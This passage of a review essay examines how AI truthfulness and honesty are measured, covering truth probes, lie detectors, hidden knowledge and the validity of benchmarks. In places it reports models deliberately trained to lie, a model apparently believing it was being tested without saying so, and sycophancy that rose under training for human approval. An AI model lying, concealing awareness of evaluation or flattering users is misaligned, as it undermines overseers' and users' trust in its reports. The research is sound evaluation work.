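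In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice on each review, and CCS predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In another test, the prompt described Alice as always giving the wrong topic for texts about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS probes predicted her answer on those texts, although they differed from the others only in their random starting values. A probe trained with labels worked well in all the experiments, so the activations contained the right answer, but CCS had found something more prominent.

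Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may have detected whether the word Alice used matched the word at the end of the prompt, rather than her opinion itself. In either case, the probes did not detect what the model knew.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) reached a similar conclusion in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They tested CCS and another group's probe, which was trained with labels, on a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters. Both failed to generalise in very basic ways. They also argue that consistency alone can't identify truth. Popular beliefs are consistent too, since people who accept a statement usually reject its negation. A model is more likely to represent popular belief than the number of letters in a question, because popular belief helps it predict what people will write. A probe that tracked popular belief would confidently classify the misconceptions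 in TruthfulQA as true.

### The Trilemma of Truth

Most probes also can only label a statement true or false, even if the model has never come across its subject. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) add a third label, "neither", in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*. They tested 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters on more than 22,000 statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words. The "neither" statements use invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", so no model could have learned whether they are true.

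The paper's own probe, sAwMIL, has a separate direction for each class and examines every token instead of only the last. "The city of Riga is in Latvia" has no truth value until the word "Latvia", but an ordinary probe that subtracts averages often classified earlier words, such as "the" and "city", with high confidence. During training, sAwMIL searches for the few tokens that carry the signal. It abstains if no class scores clearly higher than the others.

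Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad compared it with three two-class probes, a simpler three-class probe that uses only the last token, and the models' answers to a multiple-choice prompt. They let the two-class probes answer "neither" by abstaining. They judged the probes by five criteria:

| Criterion | What it requires | Which probes met it |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Correct labels for new statements on the topic used in training | Both three-class probes did well; the two-class probes did moderately well |
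| Generalisation | Correct labels on other topics | sAwMIL did best; the two-class probes transferred poorly |
| Selectivity | No "true" or "false" verdict where the model has no basis for one | sAwMIL did best; the two-class probes often failed |
| Manipulation | Shifting activations along the direction changes the model's output predictably | sAwMIL and one two-class probe had the largest effects |
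| Locality | The shift mainly affects words that bear on the statement's truth | The same two probes |

To test manipulation and locality together, the researchers cut statements off just before the answer, as in "The city of Riga is in", and shifted the activations towards or away from "true". They then compared how much this changed the probability of the correct ending and of a random ending of the same length. The difference, on a standardised scale, was 0.439 for sAwMIL's "true" direction and 0.155 for the direction found by subtracting averages. TTPD, a two-class probe that separates truth from negation, scored 0.411 but did poorly on correlation and generalisation, so a direction can affect what a model writes and still be a poor guide to truth.

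sAwMIL was the only probe that did well on all five criteria. But the random endings made the steering test fairly easy. A direction that favoured any sensible ending might pass, and comparing "Latvia" with "Estonia" would have been more demanding. The invented names may also have made "neither" too easy, because a probe could detect unfamiliar words. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad say that these statements need further validation as stand-ins for what a model doesn't know.

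"The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models" criticises other research for assuming that a model's knowledge matches the labels, yet it scores sAwMIL against labels from reference databases. Abstention helps when the model knows nothing about a city, but not when it firmly believes that the city is in the wrong country, because a probe that read this belief correctly would be marked wrong.

### Hidden knowledge

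If probes can find knowledge that a model's answers don't show, it should be possible to measure the gap. Gekhman and colleagues did this in *Inside-Out: Hidden Factual Knowledge in LLMs* (2025), with a definition of knowledge based on ranking. For each question, they pair every correct answer with every incorrect one:

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs

K measures external knowledge when the scores are the probabilities the model gives to each answer, and internal knowledge when the scores come from a probe on its activations. For example, two correct wordings and three wrong answers make six pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. If the model's probabilities score the correct answer higher in three pairs and the probe does so in five, external knowledge is 0.50 and internal knowledge is 0.83. The difference between them, about 0.33, is called hidden knowledge.

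Across three open models, internal knowledge was on average 40% higher than external knowledge in relative terms (for example, 0.70 compared with 0.50). For some questions, the probe ranked the answers perfectly even though the model hadn't produced the correct answer once in 1,000 attempts.

The probe was trained on labelled answers, but the model's probabilities were used without such training, so some of the gap between them may reflect what the probe learned about the task.

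In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a small Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters had to judge whether conclusions followed from premises. It answered "yes" all 1,200 times and was right half the time. A probe on the model's activations was right 89.8% of the time, even on kinds of argument that the probe hadn't been trained on. The model evidently computed something closely related to validity but didn't use it to answer, perhaps only because it leaned so strongly towards "yes" that nothing else could change its answer. Gekhman and colleagues' definition largely avoids this problem, because a bias that raises every answer's score equally doesn't affect the ranking.

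Such gaps don't always appear. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compared internal signals with a simpler method, which uses the probability a model gives that an answer is true. On three ordinary question sets, the simpler method scored 0.93 to 0.95 for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters (0.5 is chance), and the model's activations scored about the same. The difference was large only on TruthfulQA, where the stated probability scored 0.48 and the activations scored 0.93.

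The model might have had hidden knowledge that the myths it endorsed were false, but the 0.93 is weak evidence of this until someone repeats the comparison with the stylistic clues removed. Namjoo and colleagues could pick out many of TruthfulQA's true answers by their style, and probes learned that style on the benchmark.

### When an internal state counts as a belief

Even a very accurate probe might be reading something other than a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four conditions in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*:

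- accuracy: the state is mostly right about things the model has had the chance to learn
- coherence: its verdicts fit together logically
- uniformity: the model represents truth in the same way across different subjects
- use: the model relies on the state when it produces its output

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's tests cover most of this list. Their correlation test corresponds to accuracy, their generalisation test corresponds to uniformity, and their manipulation test gives evidence of use. The two researchers leave more demanding tests of coherence for later, such as whether a model that represents two statements as true also represents "both are true" as true. Coherence isn't enough by itself, as CCS shows, because Alice's opinions can be as coherent as the facts.

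A sceptic could reply that a state might meet all four conditions without being the model's own belief. A model that predicts text has to represent what many different people would say, so one of its internal states might represent what a well-informed writer would assert. Such a state would be accurate, coherent and useful on almost any subject, but the tests haven't shown that it is also what the model believes. In the published version of their earlier paper, *Still no lie detector for language models*, Levinstein and Herrmann reject several arguments that language models can't have beliefs at all, and say the question is empirical. That seems right, but a sceptic could still ask for better experiments.

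The conditions can also point to different states. *Not One Belief* describes an experiment by Kumaran in which models answered a question, reported their confidence and later decided whether to give the answer or abstain. Their reported confidence predicted that decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The probabilities they gave to the answer's words, once calibrated, did track whether it was right. An evaluator who wants to know whether the model "believed" its answer would have to choose between the signal that did better on accuracy and the one that seemed closer to what the model used.

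Whether the model uses an internal signal probably matters most for detecting lies. If an accurate signal doesn't affect what the model says, it doesn't show that the model contradicted its own belief.

### Turning activity into text

A probe can only detect a property that someone has thought of in advance. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes a more open-ended method. One copy of a model turns a set of activations into a written description, and another copy tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for rebuilding the activations accurately.

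Anthropic used this method when it examined Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The descriptions revealed cases in which the model seemed to believe it was being tested but didn't say so. Such a belief could change a model's answers on MASK. Anthropic checked these cases with other methods, which was necessary because training doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions. The second copy may rebuild the activations well from a description that is mostly right but has some false details.

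In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey explained why Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from trying to understand a model's mechanisms completely. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitors that only read text may miss more. Lindsey reported that translating internal activity into text is proving tractable, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools. But the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

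### Testing a probe without a record of belief

Nobody has a list of a model's beliefs to check a probe against, so researchers who label lies usually rely on the model's own answers. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses the Liars' Bench dataset, which counts a reply as a lie if the prompt instructed the model to deceive and the model gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly. This is close to MASK's method, so a probe that matches these labels can't show that MASK's assumption is correct.

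Cronbach and Meehl had no direct record of anxiety either, and they looked for results that rival explanations would not predict. For a truth probe, that means finding cases where truth and the features that usually accompany it do not occur together. When a model answers truthfully, the correct answer is also the answer it gives, so a probe trained only on such cases could be tracking either. *The Truth Was Never Gone* recommends including deceptive examples where labels exist, and testing one fixed direction in every condition. A probe refitted for each condition might pick up a different feature each time.

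von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) separated truth from role in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists, and tested eight existing probes. Many failed, especially at telling correct answers from incorrect ones given by the same character. In an easier test, where the false answers come from a conspiracy theorist and the true ones from an ordinary assistant, a probe could succeed just by recognising the role.

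Researchers can also give a model a belief and test whether a probe detects it. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) did this with 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they believed. Cooney confirmed the beliefs in the models' written reasoning and checked that they carried over to new tasks. When 31 models were simply prompted to lie, both of the probes tested worked better on the more capable models, but their performance dropped sharply on the 13 specially trained models.

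A model judge that read the written reasoning still reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, where 0.5 is chance. The judge had an advantage because Cooney had selected beliefs that were visible in that reasoning. Beliefs that researchers plant may also differ from those a model picks up in ordinary training. Even so, the drop is good evidence that success on lies produced on request doesn't carry over to other lies. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what models believe.

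Steering could provide a harder test than the one in *The Trilemma of Truth*. An evaluator could shift the activations for "Riga is in Estonia" in the direction of "true". If that direction represents belief, the model should also change its answers to related questions, such as which language most people in Riga speak. If only the next word changes, the direction probably has more to do with wording than belief.

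A probe should also beat asking the model. Anthropic reports on its Alignment Science Blog that models asked to judge their own statements rated a truthful statement above a lie in about 82% of pairs on average, even though the researchers had trained some of them to lie. The best technique Anthropic tried also relied on asking questions, but it used a model with extra training in honesty as the judge and raised the figure to about 88%.

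## What the nine cases share and where they differ

A probe, a physician's checklist and a visitor's vote work very differently, but each produces a score that people treat as evidence of something they can't observe. The table compares the nine cases.

| Case | Property named | Thing scored | Standard of correctness | Best evidence for the measure | Best evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
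| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | Answers to questions about popular misconceptions | Reference answers, mostly from Wikipedia | Larger models of 2021 did worse on these questions but better on matched control questions | A classifier that sees only style labels 69% of the answers correctly |
| MMLU and later exams | Knowledge | A chosen option or short written answer | A stored answer key | Scores rose steeply on exams with different questions and formats | About 6% of MMLU questions have a fault, and far more in some subjects |
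| SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience | Knowledge and awareness of its limits | Right, wrong and skipped answers | Reference answers with a source | Two models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in how often they are wrong | The questions are rare facts that models find hard |
| Claim-by-claim checks | Accuracy of long answers | Share of claims with support | Wikipedia, search results or the cited page | Two careful readers agreed on 92.5% of claims | Unsupported claims can be true and supported ones false |
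| Human raters | Correctness | A rater's verdict | Labels from people with more time or training | Raters improved on a strong AI checker where it was unsure | Raters accepted more wrong answers from models trained on approval |
| Chatbot Arena | Helpfulness | Votes between two answers | The visitor's preference | Visitors mostly agreed with students who checked the facts | Preference scores are only weakly related to factuality scores |
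| HealthBench | Quality of health advice | Points for meeting criteria | Criteria that physicians wrote | The model judge agrees with physicians as well as they agree with each other | Nobody has shown that higher scores lead to better decisions by patients |
| MASK | Honesty | Contradictions between two of a model's own answers | The model's answer to a neutral question | GPT-4o's later admissions matched 84% of the verdicts | Some scenarios invite role-play |
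| Probes | Belief | A signal in a model's activations | Labels from databases, or logical consistency | The best probe works on new topics and can steer the output | Lie detectors did much worse on models trained to state the opposite of their beliefs |

### A review of 445 benchmarks

Nine cases can't show how common such weaknesses are. Bean and colleagues started from 46,114 papers at six leading conferences and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. GPT-4o mini screened out most of the irrelevant ones, leaving 522. Then 29 specialists sorted these by hand and answered a fixed list of questions about the 445 that qualified.

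Most of these papers (78.2%) defined what they meant to measure, but the reviewers considered 47.8% of the definitions contested. By a lenient standard, 53.4% offered evidence of validity; even an argument that the design captured users' intentions could qualify. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the other papers had little help telling real differences between models from noise.

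Two reviewers read each of 46 randomly chosen papers, and their average agreement was 0.524, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. On a yes-or-no question, that corresponds to the reviewers giving the same answer about 76% of the time. The percentages are therefore approximate. The 16.0% is probably more reliable than the 47.8%, because it is easier to see whether a paper contains a statistical test than to judge whether a definition is contested.

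The review stops at 2024 and covers only conference papers, so it leaves out HealthBench, MASK and many other tests that companies publish. The nine cases appear to be atypical in how they score answers, since exact matching played some part in 81.3% of the reviewed benchmarks, model judges in 17.1% and human ratings in 13.0%.

### Correlation with general capability

One way to test whether a benchmark measures something other than general ability is to compare the two. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) did this for many tests of safety and truthfulness in *Safetywashing*. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, including MMLU, and put them on the same scale. They then combined each model's scores into a single capability score, using the weights that made the models differ most. This score captured 70.8% of the variation across the 12 tests. Finally, they calculated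 the correlation between the models' ranking by capability and their ranking on each safety benchmark.

| Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| GPQA | 77.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Sycophancy | −66.8% |

A higher score always means better behaviour here, so the negative figure means that more capable models were more sycophantic.

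For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. Each should correlate more closely with the combined score, which averages out the quirks of single tests. If the combined score captures 70.8% of the variation, a typical capability test correlates with it at roughly 84% (the square root of 0.708), which is a better benchmark for the other two tests. TruthfulQA's correlation is close to that, while Chatbot Arena's is well below it, so Arena probably measures more that the combined score doesn't capture. With so few models, the margins of error are wide, at about 62% to 91% for TruthfulQA and 31% to 81% for Arena. The TruthfulQA figure is for the multiple-choice version, so it may not hold for the original test, in which models write their own answers.

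Ren and colleagues conclude that TruthfulQA seems to measure nothing more than accuracy. The correlation alone can't establish that. Among children, shoe size and vocabulary rise together because both increase with age, but shoe size doesn't measure vocabulary. The 26 models ranged from half a billion to more than 100 billion parameters, and almost any two things that improve with scale will correlate strongly across such a range. Two properties are separate if training can change one without changing the other. OpenAI's April 2025 update made GPT-4o much more sycophantic while its results on standard evaluations still looked good, so sycophancy can change without a matching change in capability, despite the strong correlation.

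A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good either, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. A benchmark that assigned random scores would have a correlation near zero.

The formula can matter more than the name of the property. When Ren and colleagues compared two measures of calibration with accuracy on MMLU, one had a correlation of 20.1% and the other 95.5%. The first is close to the expected calibration error used with SimpleQA. The second is the Brier score, the average squared gap between a model's stated probabilities and what turns out to be true. For right-or-wrong answers it splits into two parts:

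Brier score = average squared calibration error + average of p(1 − p)

Here p is the share of answers that are right at a given level of confidence. A model that is 90% confident and right 90% of the time scores 0 + 0.09, while one that is 60% confident and right 60% of the time scores 0 + 0.24. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second gets a worse score because fewer of its answers are right.

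### Tests that share a format

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared benchmarks with each other instead of with one general score. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, dropped eight benchmarks that were too easy or sensitive to formatting, and grouped the rest by the concept each was meant to measure. If the benchmarks measured those concepts, two reasoning tests should rank models more similarly than a reasoning test and a knowledge test do.

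Model rankings from a knowledge test and a reasoning test agreed about as well as rankings from two tests of the same kind. Desai and colleagues also found that one ability score per model predicted its answers to individual questions of both kinds about as well as separate scores for knowledge and reasoning did.

By contrast, safety benchmarks with the same label, such as bias, often agreed weakly or not at all. Desai and colleagues say that "bias" may cover several unrelated things, so this disagreement doesn't prove the tests are bad.

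Across tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted similar model rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When Desai and colleagues distinguished only between tests with a model judge and all others, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and a shared concept no longer helped predict similar rankings. These numbers may overstate the effect of format, because tests of one concept tend to use the same format, which makes the two hard to separate. But a multiple-choice version of one refusal test ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like refusal tests with a model judge.

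The method can also show that a test is misnamed. BBQ, a popular benchmark for social bias, includes a question that says Maria and John often go to the gym and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that the question can't be answered. A model that picks John may be biased, or it may reason badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests.

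Some tests did measure what they were named for. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at answering harmless ones, and tests of these two abilities clearly measured different things.

### Separating size from ability

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to build such checks into a statistical model. Kearns, who also worked on the review of 445 benchmarks, suspected that the general ability found in earlier studies was mostly a stand-in for model size. The proposed model has two parts:

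test score = weighted sum of several capabilities + error specific to the test

capability = weight × log(number of parameters) + remainder

A model's size can therefore influence a capability without being the same thing as that capability, and a faulty or oddly worded test can have its own error. The data were the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 sets of puzzles from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. Kearns transformed these scores to fit an S-shaped curve, since accuracy starts at the level of guessing and can't exceed 100%.

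In an ordinary model, with straight lines and no information about size, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tests shared. In Kearns's model, which used a curve and included size, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that allowing for size showed that the single general factor was an illusion. But a version with the curve and without size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the change seems to come from the curve rather than from size.

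Kearns then hid one set of puzzles at a time, estimated capabilities from the other 18, and predicted how the best fifth of models would do on the hidden set. The average squared error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for an existing method that doesn't allow for errors in individual tests, and 3.561 for a prediction from model size alone. The improvement over the existing method wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.637). Kearns's method predicted better on 12 of the 19 sets, and a result at least that good would happen by chance about 18% of the time. A single set accounts for about 70% of the average improvement.

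The approach is promising because its assumptions are explicit enough for others to test, but it hasn't yet been shown to predict better. The data included no tests of truthfulness or safety, so the results don't show whether honesty, for example, would separate from general ability.

### Weaknesses the cases share

In five of the nine cases, evaluators found that surface features could improve results without the quality the test was meant to measure. These features were denials on TruthfulQA, badly written wrong options on MMLU-Pro, an assertive tone in human ratings, length on Chatbot Arena, and a character's role in tests of lie detectors. They are difficult to remove because they often accompany the quality being tested. For example, true answers about superstitions are often denials.

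The meaning of a score also changes as models change. TruthfulQA, SimpleQA, Humanity's Last Exam and MASK all use questions or prompts chosen partly because existing models failed on them. This can make a new test look unrelated to general ability, because even strong models fail it, but later models don't have the same weaknesses. *Safetywashing* describes this happening to ANLI, a language test built from examples that fooled the best models of the time. ANLI may once have measured something distinct from general capability, but its correlation with capability is now 81.5%.

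Evaluators usually check an automatic grader against people, and check those people against other people. Close agreement means that one grader can replace another, but it doesn't reveal mistakes they share. Statisticians can use a small number of trusted labels to correct a model judge's bias, but *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, by the computer scientist Moritz Hardt at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes a limit that makes the problem more serious. If the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction can at most halve the number of trusted labels needed, for example from 1,000 to 500.

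A measure can weaken once developers train for it. The evidence is strongest for human approval. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, training raised approval but not correctness, and training for approval also helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. But Hardt points out that ImageNet, a test of recognising objects in photographs, kept identifying better methods through almost a decade of fierce competition among developers. One likely reason for the difference is that persuasion can win a rater's approval but can't improve a program's score for labelling photographs.

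### Where the standard lies outside opinion

Some verdicts don't depend on anyone's judgement. A computer can run a program against a set of tests, a proof can settle a mathematics question, and opening a link shows whether it leads to a document. The programming task in Wen and colleagues' study, HalluHard's check for invented software packages, and parts of the exams use standards of this kind.

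Most of the facts in TruthfulQA, SimpleQA and biographies also depend on the state of the world, but evaluators learn them from other people's writing. Answer keys can be wrong, but critics can demonstrate the errors, as they did for virology in MMLU and chemistry in Humanity's Last Exam.

HealthBench depends more on opinion, because its criteria and their weights record what physicians consider important. Patients' later health could provide an outside standard, but the test doesn't use it. On Chatbot Arena, the visitor's preference is the standard. Visitors can hardly be wrong about which answer they like, though they can be wrong about whether it is true or good for them. With MASK and probes, by contrast, the model's belief is a fact separate from the test result, but nobody has an independent record of it.

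None of the nine measures records what happened to a person who acted on an answer in everyday life. The Oxford trial came closest by recording participants' decisions about written scenarios.

The cases also score unanswered questions very differently. A model that declined every question would get a perfect score for truth on TruthfulQA and for honesty on MASK, but 0% on Humanity's Last Exam. Two tests can therefore rank the same models differently because of how they score caution, even if both measure what they are supposed to.

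### Definitions or rankings

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) quotes the researchers Bowman and Dahl, who knew of no simple test of whether a benchmark is valid. The statistical methods above haven't provided one, and researchers disagree about what to do instead.

*Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that evaluators work the way social scientists do when they measure things like democracy or ideology. An evaluator would start with the loose everyday concept, write an explicit definition of what to look for, build the instrument, and only then collect scores. To measure text that demeans social groups, for example, the definition might list patterns such as comparing a group to animals or to a disease. The evaluator would then check both the definition and the instrument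 for validity.

The best argument for a written definition is that it separates two kinds of disagreement. Someone with a disability may object, without needing to understand any code, that the list leaves out calling disabled people "inspirational". Someone else may find that a bug leaves one pattern out of the total. Without a written definition, these objections get mixed up, and when two tests give different results, nobody can tell which one failed. Desai and colleagues ran into this problem with safety benchmarks.

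Wallach and colleagues argue that existing tests, which some say "kind of work", are no longer good enough now that so many people use the systems. They accept that change will take a lot of work and that nobody can say definitively how much validity is sufficient. A good definition also doesn't guarantee a good test. MASK's procedure, for example, checks only part of its makers' definition of a lie.

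Hardt argues, by contrast, that benchmarks can be useful without such foundations. He grants most of the usual criticisms and writes that benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did". He attributes this to rankings, which carry over from one test to another even when scores don't. Models rank in much the same order on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, as on ImageNet. Researchers also built ImageNot, a noisy collection from the web that they made as unlike ImageNet as possible. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the order stayed the same. A developer can therefore use a test that represents the world badly to find the better of two methods.

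Some similar evidence comes from text models. *SHELF* (2026) compares rankings of embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers, on synthetic and natural material. For an early set of models, rankings on the synthetic test of classifying texts by subject correlated at 0.877 and 0.777 with rankings on two natural collections.

A test can also be defended by how well it predicts. Cronbach and Meehl observed that a test whose scores forecast later results needs little theory. The method by Ruan and colleagues, which Kearns tried to improve, compresses a few benchmark scores into three numbers per model. It used the results of weaker models to predict how stronger ones would do on other complex tasks, and it was more accurate than predictions based on model size or computing power. For a developer who wants to know whether the next model will manage a task, accurate prediction may be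 all the validity needed.

Hardt himself says that model rankings, though stable in the ImageNet years, are not stable across today's collections of language tasks. Developers train their models on different and often secret data, so a worse model may rank higher because it was trained more for the test. He suggests training every model on the same material before testing it. *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) also argues that rankings are stable only when all the models have trained on the same data.

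When a leaderboard combines many tasks, adding a weak model can also change which of two strong ones is first. Suppose a leaderboard averages ranks over five tasks, and model A beats model B on three of them, so A's average rank is 1.4 and B's is 1.6. Model C is then added, and it comes last on those three tasks but between B and A on the other two. A's average becomes 1.8 and B's stays at 1.6, so B takes the lead, although neither A nor B has changed.

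*BenchBrowser* (2026) gives more direct evidence against relying on rankings. In its experiments, the ranking of models was mostly stable across different samples of questions from the same benchmark. But that ranking often differed from the one on questions from elsewhere that were meant for the same use, and the correlation was sometimes near zero or negative. Together with Desai and colleagues' results, this suggests that rankings carry over from one test to another best for general capability, where a test's name matters least, and much less well for properties such as bias.

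A ranking also doesn't show whether the best model is good enough. In the original MASK study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied less often than GPT-4o but still lied in more than a quarter of cases. Anyone who sets a limit, as xAI did when it capped dishonesty on MASK at 50%, needs the score itself to be accurate, not just the ranking.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, take a position between the two camps. They treat validity as a property of the conclusion drawn from a test, not of the test itself. A score supports a conclusion only under certain assumptions, so a researcher should state the conclusion and the assumptions it needs, look for evidence for and against those assumptions, and narrow the conclusion if the evidence is weak.

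Some claims based on SimpleQA scores need more support than others. To conclude that one model would recall more facts of the same kind than another, an evaluator needs enough questions and some assurance that neither model has trained on them. To conclude that it will mislead fewer users, the evaluator also has to assume that users ask similar questions, that the model behaves the same way in longer answers, and that people believe what it tells them. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues' results count against the assumption about longer answers.

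This seems the most workable of the three positions, because it lets developers keep using rough tests to choose between methods while requiring much more of a company that calls its model honest. Definitions are still necessary, though, because nobody can list the assumptions behind a claim about honesty without first saying what honesty is.
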